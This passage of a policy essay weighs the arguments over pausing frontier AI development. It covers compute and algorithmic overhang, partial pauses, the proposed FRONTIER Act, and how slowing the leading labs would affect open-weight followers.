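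To illustrate the problem, suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and governments ban larger runs in years 1 and 2.

| Year | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |

Developers reach size 8 in year 3 with or without a pause. Without one, researchers can first study models of size 2 and 4, find out what goes wrong and use tested models to help check the next ones. A pause means developers jump straight from size 1 to size 8. Belrose thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such sudden jumps, because people would have too little time to notice and correct mistakes.

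In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander reviewed the debate that included her essay. None of the participants defended a plain six-month pause, although many had signed the letter asking for one. The version that best withstands the objection is what he called a surgical pause, in which the leading developers would stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety research is most useful, and restart just before their rivals catch up. Its weakness is that nobody knows exactly when either moment will come. The AI Futures designs resemble this idea, and the group's members disagree about whether it is already time to slow development aggressively.

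One reply to Belrose is that governments could lift the limit in stages. In the example, a government could allow runs of size 2, 4 and 8 at six-month intervals. She answered that progress would still be faster than without a pause, and doubted that politicians would manage such a careful schedule. Governments could also limit chip production, as MIRI's treaty would allow, or companies might order fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training.

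*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped draft the treaty), argues that a longer pause would allow a larger jump in the size of training runs once it ended. The record size for an AI data centre has been doubling every seven months. If training runs could grow at the same rate, a one-year halt would leave room for a jump of about 3.3 times, a 126-day delay about 1.5 times, and a 37-day delay 13 per cent. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a halt of several years that does not restrict hardware, but a weak one to anything that Amodei has proposed.

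### What changed after AI began doing the research

Belrose also objected that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing better than GPT-4 to study. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023. He compares safety research on the models of that time, which could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for such research. The objection is much weaker now, although it would regain force if a pause lasted long enough for the available models to become poor guides to the next ones.

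Overhang, however, has become harder to prevent. According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday by mid-August. A ban on large training runs would leave those AI systems working on better methods. If methods became three times as efficient every year in the example above, the jump in year 3 would be equivalent to 216 times the computing power instead of 8 times. Spare chips are also more dangerous than in 2023 because a company can use them to run more AI researchers as soon as a pause ends.

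This is why the 2026 proposals focus more on the use of AI in research than on the size of training runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has suggested thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building applications.

Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual without government intervention. If AI is now speeding up its own development, progress may jump suddenly even without a pause, and the jump would come sooner. In that case, her argument no longer favours continuing at full speed, but it is still a good reason to plan the end of a pause as carefully as its beginning.

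### Partial pauses

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him. His pause would have covered chips and algorithms as well as training. But he feared that campaigning for such a pause might produce something worse. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

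He worried about these outcomes:

- Some countries pause and researchers move to others.
- Governments ban large training runs but not better chips, algorithms or later stages of training, so progress is extraordinarily fast when the ban ends.
- The rules are so loose that only cautious developers obey them.
- Governments restrict the use of models but not their development.

Several events of 2026 resemble items on this list. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and wanted to approve each customer's access. This restricted who could use the model but did not stop OpenAI from using it to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait depends on the company's good faith, although the embedded evaluators could make compliance easier to check.

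Karnofsky thought a partial moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even if it left out hardware and other countries, because it would show the world how seriously Americans took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement. By his reasoning, the legislation Amodei requested is more likely to help than a collection of voluntary delays, even if the law at first requires only a short delay.

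### The FRONTIER bill

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is mostly about oversight. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that large developers would have to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting their weights and deciding how to use models internally. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, adds that they would have 72 hours to report serious incidents and would appear in a public register.

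The closest thing to a pause is an emergency power that, according to PolicyRisk, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. These summaries include no limit on the pace of research.

The bill covers developers based on their computing power, revenue and spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who says the bill covers only a handful of companies, not start-ups. It would presumably cover Amazon, which released Ergo, but not a university team that fine-tuned Ergo. The Commerce Secretary could order Amazon to stop offering Ergo but could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

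Trahan's office also says officials could raise the thresholds but doesn't mention a power to lower them. Raising them would spare small companies as the industry grows. But training a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year, so a dangerous model might eventually come from a developer too small for the law to cover.

The bill had not moved past committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0*, 2026), so a new version could be quite different.

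### A wider or narrower field of builders

Rules written for the leading companies are poorly suited to open-weight developers. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a company three months behind never trains one. If Congress copied that wording, such a company could use each new model in its research immediately.

The AI Futures limits could have the opposite effect. A closed company can easily use 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers, but most people run open-weight models on machines that don't belong to the developer. Unless the rule made an exception, a small American open-weight developer might have to build a hosting business before it could train anything. That would favour companies like Amazon, which already have one.

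Under the nine-month rule, American companies would have to do their research with models at least nine months old, while anyone outside the rule could use a downloaded model only about three months behind the best public ones. Auditors inside the large companies would not see the outsiders' work. Few outsiders have enough chips to take full advantage, but Chinese laboratories do.

Whether followers catch up depends on how much they slow down when the leaders do. The table starts from a three-month gap and shows speeds relative to the present pace.

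| Leaders | Followers keep their full speed | Followers fall to two-thirds | Followers fall to one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to half speed | level after 6 months | level after 18 months | never level |
| Halt | level after 3 months | level after 4.5 months | level after 9 months |

In most of these cases, slowing only the leaders lets more developers get close to the frontier. People who want open models to balance closed ones might welcome that. But the formal model of racing gives a reason to worry, because leaders with close rivals have less room to be cautious when they resume development.

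If the leaders slowed and the followers did not, less time would pass between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in one that anyone can download. Mozilla and others used about 20 weeks of that time to repair their software, and the next group of defenders would have less. The followers would not reach any given level of ability sooner than they otherwise would, and they would reach it later if they depend on copying.
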